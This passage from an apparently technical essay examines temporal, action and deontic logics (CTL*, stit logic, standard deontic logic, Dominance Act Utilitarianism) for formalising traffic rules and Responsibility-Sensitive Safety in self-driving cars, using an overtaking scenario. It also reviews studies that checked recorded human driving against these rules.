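CTL* can express that something is possible. The formula A G(*out* → E F ¬*out*) means that whenever the car is in the other lane, it can still return. No linear formula can express this, because whether the car could have returned depends on histories that did not happen. For the same reason, checking the formula against a recording of the drive also requires a model of what else could have happened.

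CTL requires an A or E directly in front of every temporal operator, while CTL* lets these operators combine freely. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the car can get past the van and never crash. In CTL* this is E(G ¬*crash* ∧ F *past*). The CTL formula EG ¬*crash* ∧ EF *past* is weaker, because its two halves can be true on different histories. Consider a tree with only two histories, STOP and the version of GO in which nobody brakes. In STOP the car never crashes, but it also never gets past the van. In GO it clears the van after 4.8 s and hits the oncoming car after 5.4 s. The CTL formula is therefore true and the CTL* formula is false. CTL can express this requirement with a longer formula, but it can't express every such combination.

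Among the histories that begin with GO, E F(*past* ∧ ¬*crash*) is true and A G ¬*crash* is false. The outcome depends on whether the oncoming driver brakes, but the operators of CTL* do not distinguish this branching from the car's own choice between GO and WAIT.

### Recorded traffic against the formulas

In 2020, two groups in Munich each formalised a set of German traffic rules and tested them on recordings of human drivers. Most earlier work had treated single rules. Both studies are early, and their figures should be interpreted with some caution.

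Esterle and colleagues wrote six rules for dual carriageways in LTL: no passing on the right, a safe gap behind when changing lanes, a clear speed advantage when overtaking, a safe distance to the vehicle ahead, no acceleration while being overtaken, and alternate merging where a lane ends. Each has the form G(premise → conclusion). A program turned each formula into an automaton, which read recorded traffic step by step. The recordings came from the public INTERACTION dataset and showed two busy merging areas, one in Germany and one in China.

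The study gives no overall share of drivers who complied. About 1% of the vehicles in the German scene and more than 2% in the Chinese one broke the merging rule. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. That rate falls almost to zero when divided by the length of the whole recording, because the premise "the car is changing lanes" is true only for an instant. Esterle and colleagues also used the recordings to correct their predicates, reasoning that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates an error in the formula. The results are therefore not an independent test of the formulas.

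Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic (MTL) to write nine rules for interstates, based on German law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The ninth concerns traffic on access ramps, which the highD scenes did not contain.

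| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake without need | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Do not reverse or turn round | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight together | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores carry little information. Nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or turned round, and there was never enough congestion to require an emergency lane. An implication with a false premise is true, so every driver counted as complying with the emergency-lane rule. Each vehicle was also recorded for only several seconds, and a longer recording would give each driver more chances to break a rule.

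The score for distance is low even though the formula's parameters are lenient. The safe distance is the follower's braking distance minus the leader's, plus the distance covered during the follower's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking at 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, and a reaction time of 0.3 s, which suits a computer better than a person. For two cars at 130 km/h, this gives 65.2 − 62.1 + 10.8, or about 14 m. Esterle and colleagues use a reaction time of one second, which would raise the distance to about 39 m, and fewer drivers would have complied.

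The last row of the table is less bad than it looks, because fewer than 2% of vehicles can have broken more than one rule. The shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. Perhaps few drivers both tailgated and sped because a driver close behind another vehicle has little room to speed.

Later studies have extended these checks to other roads. At two German intersections, Maierhofer and colleagues found that about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. They call this comparatively low because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign, and those that did often rolled over the line at low speed. *Towards Vision Zero* (2025) reports on 128 days of motorway recordings, with 831,969 vehicles. In the direction with a 120 km/h limit, 26.08% exceeded it. This is close to the 22% who broke the speed rule in 2020, although that rule also includes limits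 for trucks and for visibility. *SinD 2.0* (2026) covers intersections with traffic lights in several Chinese cities and reports red-light running rates of up to 18.06% for motor vehicles, depending on the site. Neither count required temporal logic. Both confirm that a self-driving car cannot be designed on the assumption that the people around it follow the rules.

Researchers have also become more explicit about what a compliance score measures. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) scores a planner on each of 25 rules by the share of all time steps without a violation, including steps when the rule does not apply. If a rule applies 5% of the time and the car breaks it for half of that time, the car scores 97.5%. The paper notes that rules that rarely apply get high scores almost automatically, and it uses the scores only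 to compare two planners in the same scenes. Even replayed expert driving breaks some of the rules at high rates.

Human violations matter more now that cars learn to drive from examples. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests a driving model on rules from the UK Highway Code. After training on expert demonstrations, the model kept the safe-speed rule in nearly every condition, but on icy roads it complied only 43.6% of the time. The paper attributes this to the demonstrations, which do not always comply. Further training with the rules as a reward raised the figure to 100%. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues want designers to state the rules explicitly in one central place in the software and to ensure compliance with formal methods. They argue that compliance is fully within a car's control unless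 other road users break the rules.

### A false formula and a norm in force

In the 2020 recordings, the safe-distance formula is false for 37% of the vehicles. That would refute a description of how people drive, but the formula is a norm, so the drivers are at fault. The temporal operators G, F and U don't express this difference; G, for example, means "always", not "ought". The person who sets up the monitor decides that "false" counts as a violation by the driver rather than as a mistake in the formula.

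The operators of CTL* do not express obligation. If φ is the rule, A G φ is false if the car can break it, and E G φ means only that the car can keep it. Manas and colleagues therefore treat deontic logic as a separate line of work from the temporal logics, in which laws are treated as obligations that a driver may sometimes have good reason to break.

If the car is still in the other lane five seconds after passing the van, the formula is false whatever the car does next. Returning one second later and staying out for another minute give the same truth value, and the same robustness if the car was equally far over the line during the five seconds. The car still ought to return at once, but the formula does not express that obligation after the deadline.

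## Actions, and what the car can guarantee

The tree of histories shows that GO can end in two ways, but it does not show that the oncoming driver decides which. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish between what a car will do, can do, sees to it that it does, and ought to do, which helps to identify what the tree leaves out. For example, the LTL formula F *past* ∧ G ¬*crash* means that the car *will* get past the van without a head-on collision. It is true if the car chooses GO and the driver brakes.

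CTL* offers E(F *past* ∧ G ¬*crash*) for the claim that the car *can* get past, but this formula is true if the car gets past without a crash in just one history, even if that history depends on another driver braking. CTL* cannot express that the car *sees to it* that it gets past. Suppose two trees have the same branches and the same propositional letters true at every moment, but the car picks the branch in one tree and the oncoming driver picks it in the other. Every CTL* formula has the same truth value in both trees, because its truth depends only on the branches and the letters. Expressing what the car *ought* to do requires yet another operator.

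Logicians have two main ways of adding actions to a logic, dynamic logic and stit logic (short for "sees to it that"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) traces the first to computer scientists who wanted to analyse programs, and the second to the philosopher Nuel Belnap and his collaborators. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, illustrate the difference with someone who switches on a computer. Stit logic formalises sentences like "I bring it about that the computer is on", which mention only a result. If the speaker adds "by pushing the power button", the sentence also mentions the means, and a logic needs names for actions to express the means.

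### Actions as named steps

A model of dynamic logic consists of states and arrows between them, each labelled with an action. [*a*]φ means that φ is true after every possible execution of the action *a*, and ⟨*a*⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. Let *crashed* be true in a state if a head-on collision has happened. In the van scene, two GO arrows leave the starting state, one to a state where the car is safely past the van and one to a state where it has crashed. So ⟨GO⟩¬*crashed* is true in the starting state and [GO]¬*crashed* is false. [STOP]¬*crashed* is true there because no STOP arrow leads to a collision.

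Engineers can build complex actions from simple ones, much as in a programming language. *a*; *b* means "*a*, then *b*", *a* ∪ *b* means "*a* or *b*", *a*\* means "*a*, any number of times", and φ? is a test that lets the program continue only if φ is true. WAIT then becomes a short program:

(¬*gone*?; *hold*)\*; *gone*?; *overtake*

The car waits, one time step at a time, until the oncoming car has passed, and then overtakes. This notation is close to what a planner produces, and an engineer can prove properties of the whole program from its parts, since [*a*; *b*]φ is equivalent to [*a*][*b*]φ.

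However, [*a*]φ only concerns executions that terminate. If the oncoming driver parks before she reaches the van, the program for WAIT never terminates, and [WAIT]φ is then true for every φ, including "the car is past the van". An engineer therefore has to prove separately that the program terminates.

Deontic action logic also names actions, but it has no states for them to lead to, so it can forbid GO but has no formula that connects GO with a collision. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* uses Krister Segerberg's version, in which α ⊔ β is a free choice between two actions and α ⊓ β is their parallel execution. This version treats an action as the collection of all the ways of performing it, so "cross the line while signalling" is a special case of "cross the line". If crossing is forbidden, *cross* ⊓ *signal* is forbidden too.

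Neither logic can express who brought about a result. Suppose the car chooses GO, the driver brakes hard, and nobody is hurt. A GO arrow leads from the start to the safe state, although the outcome depended on the driver's braking. Herzig and colleagues describe a version of dynamic logic in which each action names its agent, as in *car*:GO. *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) treats each event as the product of actions by the system and its environment, so GO with braking and GO without it would be two different events. Both approaches record who did what, but not who brought about the safe outcome. Standard dynamic logic cannot even state which of its possible actions the car actually performs.

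### Choices that divide the histories

Stit logic starts from the observation that an agent usually cannot choose a single future but can rule some out. Let H be the set of histories that pass through the present moment. Each agent's options divide H into non-overlapping cells. An agent acts by choosing a cell, so an action is the set of histories that it leaves open.

Other road users are agents too, and their choices divide the same histories along different lines. For the van scene, assume that the pedestrian stays put, that no third car comes, and that the car and the oncoming driver each make one choice at the start. The driver either brakes enough to make room for an overtaking car or does not. This gives six histories:

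| The car's choice | Oncoming driver brakes | Oncoming driver does not brake | Does the choice guarantee that there is no head-on collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | h1: the car stays behind the van | h2: the car stays behind the van | Yes |
| GO | h3: the car gets past the van unharmed | h4: the cars collide after 5.4 s | No |
| WAIT | h5: the driver goes by a little later, then the car passes the van | h6: the driver goes by, then the car passes the van | Yes |

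The car chooses a row and the driver chooses a column. The car's cell for GO is {h3, h4}, and the driver's cell for braking is {h1, h3, h5}.

Let |φ| be the set of histories in H on which φ is true, and let Choice(h) be the car's cell that contains the history h. The Chellas stit operator, which takes its name from the philosopher Brian Chellas, has the following definition:

[*car* cstit: φ] is true on h exactly when Choice(h) ⊆ |φ|

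The symbol ⊆ means that every history in the cell belongs to |φ|. Let φ be G ¬*crash*, the statement that there is never a head-on collision. φ is false only on h4, so |φ| is {h1, h2, h3, h5, h6}.

1. On h1 and h2 the car's cell is {h1, h2}, which lies inside |φ|. By choosing STOP, the car sees to it that there is no collision.
2. On h5 and h6 the cell is {h5, h6}, which also lies inside |φ|, so the same is true of WAIT.
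3. On h3 the cell is {h3, h4}, and h4 lies outside |φ|. The car does not see to it that there is no collision, even though there is none on h3.

On h3, where the car chooses GO and the driver brakes, it is the driver who sees to it that there is no collision, because no history in her cell {h1, h3, h5} contains one.

It is less helpful for assigning blame in h4, where the cars collide. The car did not see to it that they collided, because its cell for GO also contains h3, where they do not. The driver did not see to it either, because the driver's cell {h2, h4, h6} contains two histories without a collision. Only the car and the driver together saw to it, because their joint choice leaves h4 as the only history. To blame the car rather than the driver, an investigator also needs a norm, such as the ban on crossing the line.

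A guarantee also depends on which histories the engineer includes in the model. If the driver can swerve across the centre line, STOP and WAIT no longer guarantee that the car avoids a head-on collision. If the pedestrian can step out, each of the six histories splits in two. WAIT then no longer guarantees that nobody gets hurt, because she may step out within the 3.5 m the car needs to stop from 15 km/h.

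### Results that could have failed

The Chellas operator has an odd consequence. If φ is true on every history in H, then every cell lies inside |φ|, so every agent sees to it that φ. In the van scene, the car sees to it that the van is in its lane, and so does the pedestrian. If a car on black ice is going to slide into the next lane whatever it does, it sees to it that it changes lanes. The deliberative stit operator excludes such cases with a second condition:

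[*car* dstit: φ] is true on h exactly when Choice(h) ⊆ |φ| and |φ| ≠ H

There must be some history on which φ fails. Because φ is true throughout the cell that the car has chosen, that history must be in another of the car's cells. The condition therefore implies that the car had an alternative that did not guarantee φ. The car on black ice had no such alternative, so it does not see to its lane change in this sense. In the van scene, φ fails on h4, so both operators give the same results for STOP, GO and WAIT.

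If □φ means "φ is true on every history in H", each operator can be defined using the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the equivalences: [*car* dstit: φ] is equivalent to [*car* cstit: φ] ∧ ¬□φ, and [*car* cstit: φ] is equivalent to [*car* dstit: φ] ∨ □φ. The Chellas operator is easier to reason with because a car that sees to it that A ∧ B also sees to it that A and sees to it that B. This inference can fail for the deliberative operator. A car that chooses STOP deliberatively sees to it that both the car stays behind the van and the van is in the car's lane, since the conjunction would have been false under GO. But it does not deliberatively see to it that the van is in its lane, because that is true on every history in H.

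The deliberative operator can also express refraining. The formula [*car* dstit: ¬[*car* dstit: φ]] says that the car sees to it that it does not see to it that φ. If φ is again the absence of a head-on collision, the formula is true when the car chooses GO, because it could have ruled out a collision but did not. To refrain from refraining, the car must choose STOP or WAIT, which are also the choices by which it sees to it that φ. This equivalence between refraining from refraining and doing holds in general.

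Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this equivalence in their proof about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under those rules, a car is only responsible for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that it may refrain from refraining from facilitating an accident between two other cars, so by the equivalence it may facilitate one. The proof is valid, but it translates "facilitate" as "see to it that", which is questionable. In one of their examples, a car brakes repeatedly, so the car behind it brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. If the third driver could have reacted in time, the first car made the accident possible, or more likely, but did not guarantee it.

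### What the car is able to do

The standard stit formula for ability is ◇[*car* cstit: φ], where ◇ means "on at least one history in H". The car is able to bring φ about if one of its choices guarantees φ. Let φ now be "the car gets past the van without a head-on collision". The formula is true in the table because WAIT guarantees φ. If we delete the row for WAIT, CTL*'s E φ remains true because of h3, but the stit formula becomes false, because STOP leaves the car behind the van and GO leaves the outcome to the driver.

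This is a strict standard. Herzig and colleagues contrast it with the philosopher Anthony Kenny's notion of ability, on which someone can do something if they usually succeed when they try under normal conditions. An expert darts player can hit the bullseye in this sense, even though any throw might miss. When engineers say that a car can stop within 23 m, they mostly mean something closer to Kenny's notion, since a burst tyre could prevent the car from stopping in that distance. According to Herzig and colleagues, nobody has yet formalised Kenny's notion satisfactorily.

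### Two road users and one gap

No box in the table is empty, because stit logic requires agents to be independent. For any combination of simultaneous choices, one for each agent, at least one history must belong to all of those choices. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) calls this principle pivotal.

Herzig and colleagues describe a case that makes it look doubtful. Two people want to enter a room, and either can go in if the other does nothing, but the door is too narrow for both at once. The lane beside the van is also too narrow for both the car and the oncoming driver. If each could choose to *get through* the gap within the next five seconds, there would have to be a history on which both do. The choices in the model must therefore be attempts, which can fail, and GO must mean that the car sets out to overtake.

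Independence also implies that no agent can make another act at the same moment. If the car sees to it that the driver sees to it that φ, then φ was already true on every history. Yet people do say that a car that pulled out in front of them forced them to brake. An older family of logics, built on "brings it about that", does not assume independence and leaves room for such statements. Stit logic can come close with the help of "next":

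[*car* cstit: X □(¬*brakes* → F *crash*)]

The car sees to it that, at the next moment, every history on which the driver does not brake leads to a collision. The formula is true of GO if by that moment the car can no longer pull up behind the van. The driver can still choose whether to brake, but the car has made sure that only braking can prevent a collision.

### Choices that take time

The table treats each manoeuvre as a single instantaneous choice, but GO takes almost six seconds. Treating the manoeuvres this way violates a further principle of stit logic, which van Berkel and Lyon call "no choice between undivided histories". If two histories are still together at the next moment, no agent can choose one of them now and exclude the other. STOP and WAIT both begin with the car slowing down, and they diverge only after the oncoming car has gone by. At the start, therefore, the car has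 only two cells, {h3, h4} for GO and {h1, h2, h5, h6} for slowing down.

Slowing down still guarantees that the car avoids a head-on collision in these six histories. But it does not guarantee that the car gets past the van, because the cell includes h1 and h2, and getting past requires a second choice later. In a fuller tree, the car could also slow down and then pull out too early, so its first choice would not even guarantee that it avoids a collision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider it unlikely that any present action can guarantee this over a long horizon, and suggest that a lower-level, higher-rate controller could handle the rest.

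Later choices do not solve the problem with GO, however. A car that sets out at 50 km/h could monitor the oncoming driver and give up if she does not brake. Since it needs about 23 m to stop, it has to give up within the first 37 m, or 2.7 s. It enters the other lane after 2.2 s. If the driver only then realises what is happening and takes one second to react, she begins to brake after 3.2 s. By that time the car can no longer stop behind the van, so it has to commit to passing before it can detect whether she will brake.

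Several logics combine stit with temporal operators to describe sequences of choices. ◇[*car* cstit: X φ] means that the car can act now so that φ is true at the next moment. If φ is itself a formula of this kind, the whole formula describes a two-step plan. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use this formula for legal powers, such as the power to take on an obligation by accepting an offer. Their logic has "next", "until" and an operator for what all agents bring about together. They prove that their axioms yield every valid formula and that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. The algorithm may be slow, since they cite a result for a closely related logic that the time needed to test whether a formula can be true may grow doubly exponentially with its length. Their own logic also counts steps and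 lacks time intervals like MTL's, so the way it expresses a five-second limit again depends on the sampling rate.

*Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics* (2019) supplies proof systems for several of these logics, and *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022) mentions a proposal by Boudou and Lorini to add stit operators to CTL*, a logic that engineers already use. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that an agent has a strategy (a plan for all its later choices) that ensures a result whatever the others do. In the van scene, the car has a strategy for getting past the van safely, which is to slow down first and overtake later. As Herzig and colleagues point out, this logic cannot represent what an agent actually does, so it cannot express that the car is following the strategy.

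### Knowing which action will work

In ordinary stit logic, actions have no names, which is a problem when the car lacks information. Suppose its sensors detect a person lying in the road but not which side the person is on. If the person is on the left, steering right guarantees a miss, and if the person is on the right, steering left does. In either case ◇[*car* cstit: *miss*] is true, and the car's software can infer this. But the car cannot use this ability, because it does not know which action will work. Stit logic has no direct way to express that knowledge, because "steering left" in one case and "steering left" in the other are two separate sets of histories, and nothing in the model marks them as the same manoeuvre.

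Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, therefore add action types, which are labels that choices at different moments can share. They use these to define a kind of ability that depends on knowledge, in which the car can make sure of missing the person only if it knows of one type of action that guarantees this. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, accept that this solves Horty and Pacuit's puzzles but object that it has major technical drawbacks. Logicians can also convert a model with action types into one without them, in which "it is possible that the car knowingly sees to it that φ" expresses the same ability. The argument for action types is stronger for a self-driving car than in philosophy, because the car's planner already works with a fixed list of manoeuvres and has to pass one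 to the controller.

Andreas Herzig and Emiliano Lorini instead added agency to dynamic logic. According to *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments*, a formula such as [*car*:WAIT]φ in their Dynamic Logic of Agency means that the car ensures φ by performing an action of type WAIT. The formula thus specifies the agent, the means and the result. The logic also includes the operator ◇ from stit logic, so it can express that a car that chose GO could have chosen WAIT.

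## Obligation, permission and prohibition

When a car chooses GO, the logics of action can express that it could have chosen WAIT, but not that it should have. A language needs an obligation operator to express that. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that necessity cannot replace obligation, because □φ → φ is valid (whatever is necessary is true), while a car may fail to do what it ought to do.

### Standard deontic logic

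Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator to propositional logic. Oφ means that φ ought to be the case. (O no longer means "once", and P will now mean "permitted" instead of "previously".) A prohibition is an obligation that something not be the case, O¬φ. Something is permitted if it is not prohibited, so Pφ is short for ¬O¬φ. Besides the laws of propositional logic, SDL has two axioms and a rule:

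- O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ): if φ ought to lead to ψ, and φ ought to be the case, then so ought ψ.
- Oφ → ¬O¬φ: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Oφ.

SDL does not contain the principle Oφ → φ. (Shea-Blymyer describes SDL as an S5 logic, but this must be a slip, because S5, a logic of necessity, contains the principle.) A model consists of possible worlds, and for each world it marks at least one world as ideal, meaning that all norms are met there. Oφ is true in a world if φ is true in every world marked as ideal for it. If the ban on crossing is the only norm in the van scene, the car stays in its lane in every ideal world. O¬*c* is then true even in a world where the car chooses GO, so the norm still holds when the car violates it.

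However, some theorems of SDL are hard to accept. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross found the best known in 1941. Since φ → (φ ∨ ψ) is a theorem, the rule and the first axiom give Oφ → O(φ ∨ ψ). If the car ought to give way to the oncoming driver, it follows that it ought to give way to her or ram her. Defenders of SDL reply that the original obligation is still in force, and a car that rams the driver breaks it. This reply is good if the planner checks every manoeuvre against all its norms, but it does not help if the planner picks a derived obligation from a list and looks for the easiest way to meet it.

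### After the car has crossed the line

Suppose two norms apply in the van scene. The car must not cross the line, and if it does cross, it must return at once. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once the car has broken the first. Let *r* mean that the car returns at once from the other lane. A car cannot return from a lane it never entered, so we also treat *r* → *c* as a law of the logic.

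An engineer could write the second norm as *c* → O*r*. If the car crosses, O*r* follows. Returning implies having crossed, so O*c* follows too, which contradicts O¬*c*. The alternative, O(*c* → *r*), avoids the contradiction but is useless. It already follows from O¬*c*, and so does O(*c* → ¬*r*), which means that the car ought to stay out if it crosses. Also, O(*c* → *r*) and *c* together do not imply that the car ought to return.

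Shea-Blymyer illustrates the same problem with holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. He derives the contradiction by moving from "there is a fence" to "there ought to be a fence". SDL does not allow that step, because its necessitation rule applies only to theorems. The contradiction still follows when there is a fence, because the obligation to have a white fence implies an obligation to have a fence.

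Adding times to the norms helps in the first case. Before crossing, the car ought not to cross, and afterwards it ought to return, so the two obligations never hold at the same time. Adding times does not help with "do not cross the line, but if you cross, do it at no more than 15 km/h", where both norms concern the same act. Norms that do not contradict each other can also give strange results. Suppose that a car that crosses ought to switch on its hazard lights. If the car crosses, SDL implies that in every ideal world it stays in its own lane with its hazard lights on, a result logicians call the pragmatic oddity.

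The usual repair is a conditional obligation, O(ψ/φ), read "given φ, it ought to be that ψ". Its models rank the worlds from better to worse instead of only separating the ideal ones from the rest. O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ is true in the best of the worlds where φ is true. Suppose worlds with STOP rank highest, followed by those with WAIT and then those with GO. The car ought not to cross, because it does not cross in the best worlds. Given that it crosses, it ought to cross slowly, because the best of the remaining worlds are those with WAIT. The two norms no longer contradict each other.

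The repair does not let us infer from O(*slow*/*c*) and *c* that the car unconditionally ought to cross slowly, because that conclusion would again contradict the ban on crossing. A planner has to keep the condition on each obligation and choose the obligations whose conditions match what the car has done so far.

### Reducing obligation to necessity

In the 1950s, Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently proposed a way to manage without a special operator. In one version, the engineer adds a letter *d*, meaning that all norms are met, assumes that *d* is possible, and defines

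Oφ as □(*d* → φ)

The car ought not to cross if, necessarily, it does not cross whenever all norms are met, written □(*d* → ¬*c*). The axioms of SDL follow from ordinary laws of necessity. For example, if φ were both obligatory and forbidden, *d* would imply a contradiction and so be impossible. The reduction also avoids the original problem, because □(*d* → ¬*c*) does not imply ¬*c* when the car may be in a world where *d* is false. The reduction should appeal to engineers, who already have programs that verify statements about necessity.

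The drawback is that someone has to determine in which worlds *d* is true, which amounts to working out what the norms require. Also, *d* is either true or false, so WAIT and GO violate the ban on crossing equally, and the definition cannot express that one is the lesser breach. Ross's paradox also remains, because every theorem of SDL is still a theorem.

### Dominance Act Utilitarianism

John Horty's Dominance Act Utilitarianism (DAU) derives obligations from the choices and histories of stit logic. A model needs one further ingredient, a number for each history that measures how good it is for everyone involved. The obligations follow in four steps:

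1. One set of histories is at least as good as another if each of its members has at least as high a value as every member of the other.
2. To compare two of the car's actions, we hold the choices of all other agents fixed and compare the histories that remain. We repeat this for every combination of the others' choices. An action *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every case, and the reverse is not true.
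3. An action is *optimal* if no other available action dominates it.
4. The car ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙[*car* cstit: φ], if every optimal action guarantees φ.

Suppose a designer gives the six histories of the van scene these values, again treating each manoeuvre as a single choice:

| The car's choice | Oncoming driver brakes | Oncoming driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | 4 | 5 |
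| GO | 3 | 0 |
| WAIT | 8 | 9 |

WAIT is worth more than STOP or GO whether or not the driver brakes, so it dominates both and is the only optimal action. WAIT guarantees that the car avoids a head-on collision, gets past the van and crosses the solid line, so the car ought to do all three. If a designer gives both STOP histories a value of 10, the car ought to stay in the lane instead. The logic derives these obligations from the values the designer assigns.

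Changing one value in the table can remove an obligation. If the value of GO with a braking driver rises from 3 to 10, perhaps because nobody is hurt and the car saves time, WAIT no longer dominates GO, because 8 is less than 10. Both actions are then optimal, and only what both guarantee is obligatory. Both take the car across the line, but GO does not guarantee that the car avoids a collision, so the car is no longer obliged to avoid one. This remains true even if the value of the collision is lowered from 0 to minus a million, and whatever the probability that the driver brakes.

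DAU defines permission as SDL does. P[*car* cstit: φ] means that the car is not obliged to see to it that ¬φ. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain this as the car being able to ensure φ without violating any obligation, but their definition requires only that some optimal action leaves φ possible. With the changed values, the car therefore has permission to crash.

For a conditional obligation, DAU excludes every history in which the condition is false and repeats the comparison. If the designer gives STOP a value of 10 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged, the car ought to stay in its lane. When the condition is that the car crosses, only the histories of GO and WAIT remain, and WAIT dominates. So the car ought to let the oncoming driver pass first if it crosses at all. Both obligations hold in the same model, as they should.

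The method fails once the breach is unavoidable. Van Berkel and Lyon's axioms for a deontic stit logic with time include the principle that an agent ought to do only what it can do, so a car on black ice that is bound to slide over the line has no obligation to stay in its lane. Another axiom makes whatever is true on every history obligatory, so the car ought to slide over the line. Van Berkel and Lyon also define a deliberative "ought", which does not apply to unavoidable outcomes. This removes the absurd duty to slide but does not restore the prohibition on crossing the line. A planner does not need duties that it cannot meet, but losing them is more serious for an investigator. Shea-Blymyer counts the loss as a flaw, since people seem able to reason about norms that nobody can meet.

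Van Berkel and Lyon also show that the logic doesn't depend on numbers. They use models that mark some of each agent's choices as ideal, and they prove that one can convert these models into models with values without changing which formulas are valid. Ross's paradox arises in both versions, because an action that guarantees φ also guarantees φ ∨ ψ.

### The rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

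Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gave Shea-Blymyer and Abbas a realistic set of norms on which to try DAU. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as an interpretation of the "duty of care" in tort law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. They do not promise that a car will never be in an accident, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours close in on it. They want to guarantee that it never causes one. The model formalises five rules:

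1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Never cut in recklessly.
3. Accept the right of way when others yield it, but do not seize it.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Prevent any accident that you can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the model computes a minimum distance from the car to the vehicle ahead:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

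If the result is negative, the distance is zero. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. During its response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at the rate a. It then brakes at the rate b, which is less than B.

In the van scene, the front vehicle is stationary, so the last term is zero. Assume a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 4 m/s². At 13.9 m/s, the car covers 6.9 m in the response time, plus 0.25 m because of the acceleration. It is then travelling at 14.9 m/s and needs another 27.7 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 35 m. Behind a vehicle that is also moving at 50 km/h and can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be about 23 m.

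In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes each such rule as a condition that the car can check now and a response that keeps it safe from then on. Here the condition is the distance and the response is to brake. Because the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. It is therefore enough to prove that the cars do not touch at those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a KeYmaera X proof for motion along the lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement.

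The guarantee depends on how other drivers behave, as GO shows. For cars that approach each other, RSS adds their stopping distances and requires the one on the wrong side to brake harder. If the oncoming driver brakes at 3 m/s² and the other values are as before for both cars, the safe distance is about 79 m. The oncoming driver is still 90 m away when the car enters the other lane, so this formula does not forbid GO. But 0.4 s later the gap is too short, and both cars must brake to a halt. If both respond as RSS requires, they avoid a collision but stop nose to nose in the oncoming driver's lane.

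Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that a car can drive carefully and still affect other road users, because a car that waited for a gap large enough for everyone else to continue undisturbed would block traffic.

### RSS as obligations and permissions

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated rules 1 to 3 into DAU, and they revised the translation in a 2021 paper. They left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague. They also left speeds and distances out of the formulas because they wanted conclusions about the planner's decisions that do not depend on how the car moves.

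If φ means a collision with the car ahead, one version of the first rule is ⊙[*car* cstit: ¬φ]. This obligation lapses when a collision is inevitable. It is also hard to meet over a long period, since few actions can guarantee that no collision will ever occur. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore offer a second version, ⊙[*car* cstit: ¬[*car* dstit: φ]], under which the car ought to avoid deliberately ensuring a collision. This version is very weak. If we apply it to head-on collisions, even a car that chooses GO complies, because it leaves the outcome to the oncoming driver and so does not ensure a crash.

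The second rule is the obligation to avoid aggressive driving. Their formula simplifies to

⊙[*car* cstit: G ¬*reckless*]

where *reckless* means that the car is cutting in recklessly. The formula does not define recklessness, which the RSS model does with further distances and response times.

The third rule is easy to mistranslate. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote that a car ought not to proceed unless all the others give it right of way. This is equivalent to an obligation either to hold back or to be given right of way by everyone. A car sliding forward on a wet road cannot hold back, so the formula obliges it to make everyone else give way. They replaced the formula with ⊙[*car* cstit: G(¬*granted* → ¬*proceeds*)], which obliges the car not to proceed without right of way. But ¬*granted* → ¬*proceeds* is equivalent to ¬*proceeds* ∨ *granted*, so a car that cannot help proceeding still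 ought to see to it that it is granted right of way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also added an obligation on the whole group of road users to let somebody go, since everyone could obey the prohibition by standing still.

They then added a sixth rule, based on the passage about overcautious driving: a car that wants to change lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. Let *waits* mean that the car does not proceed before it is granted right of way, and *wants* that it wants to change lanes. The 2021 paper expresses assertive driving as a conditional permission:

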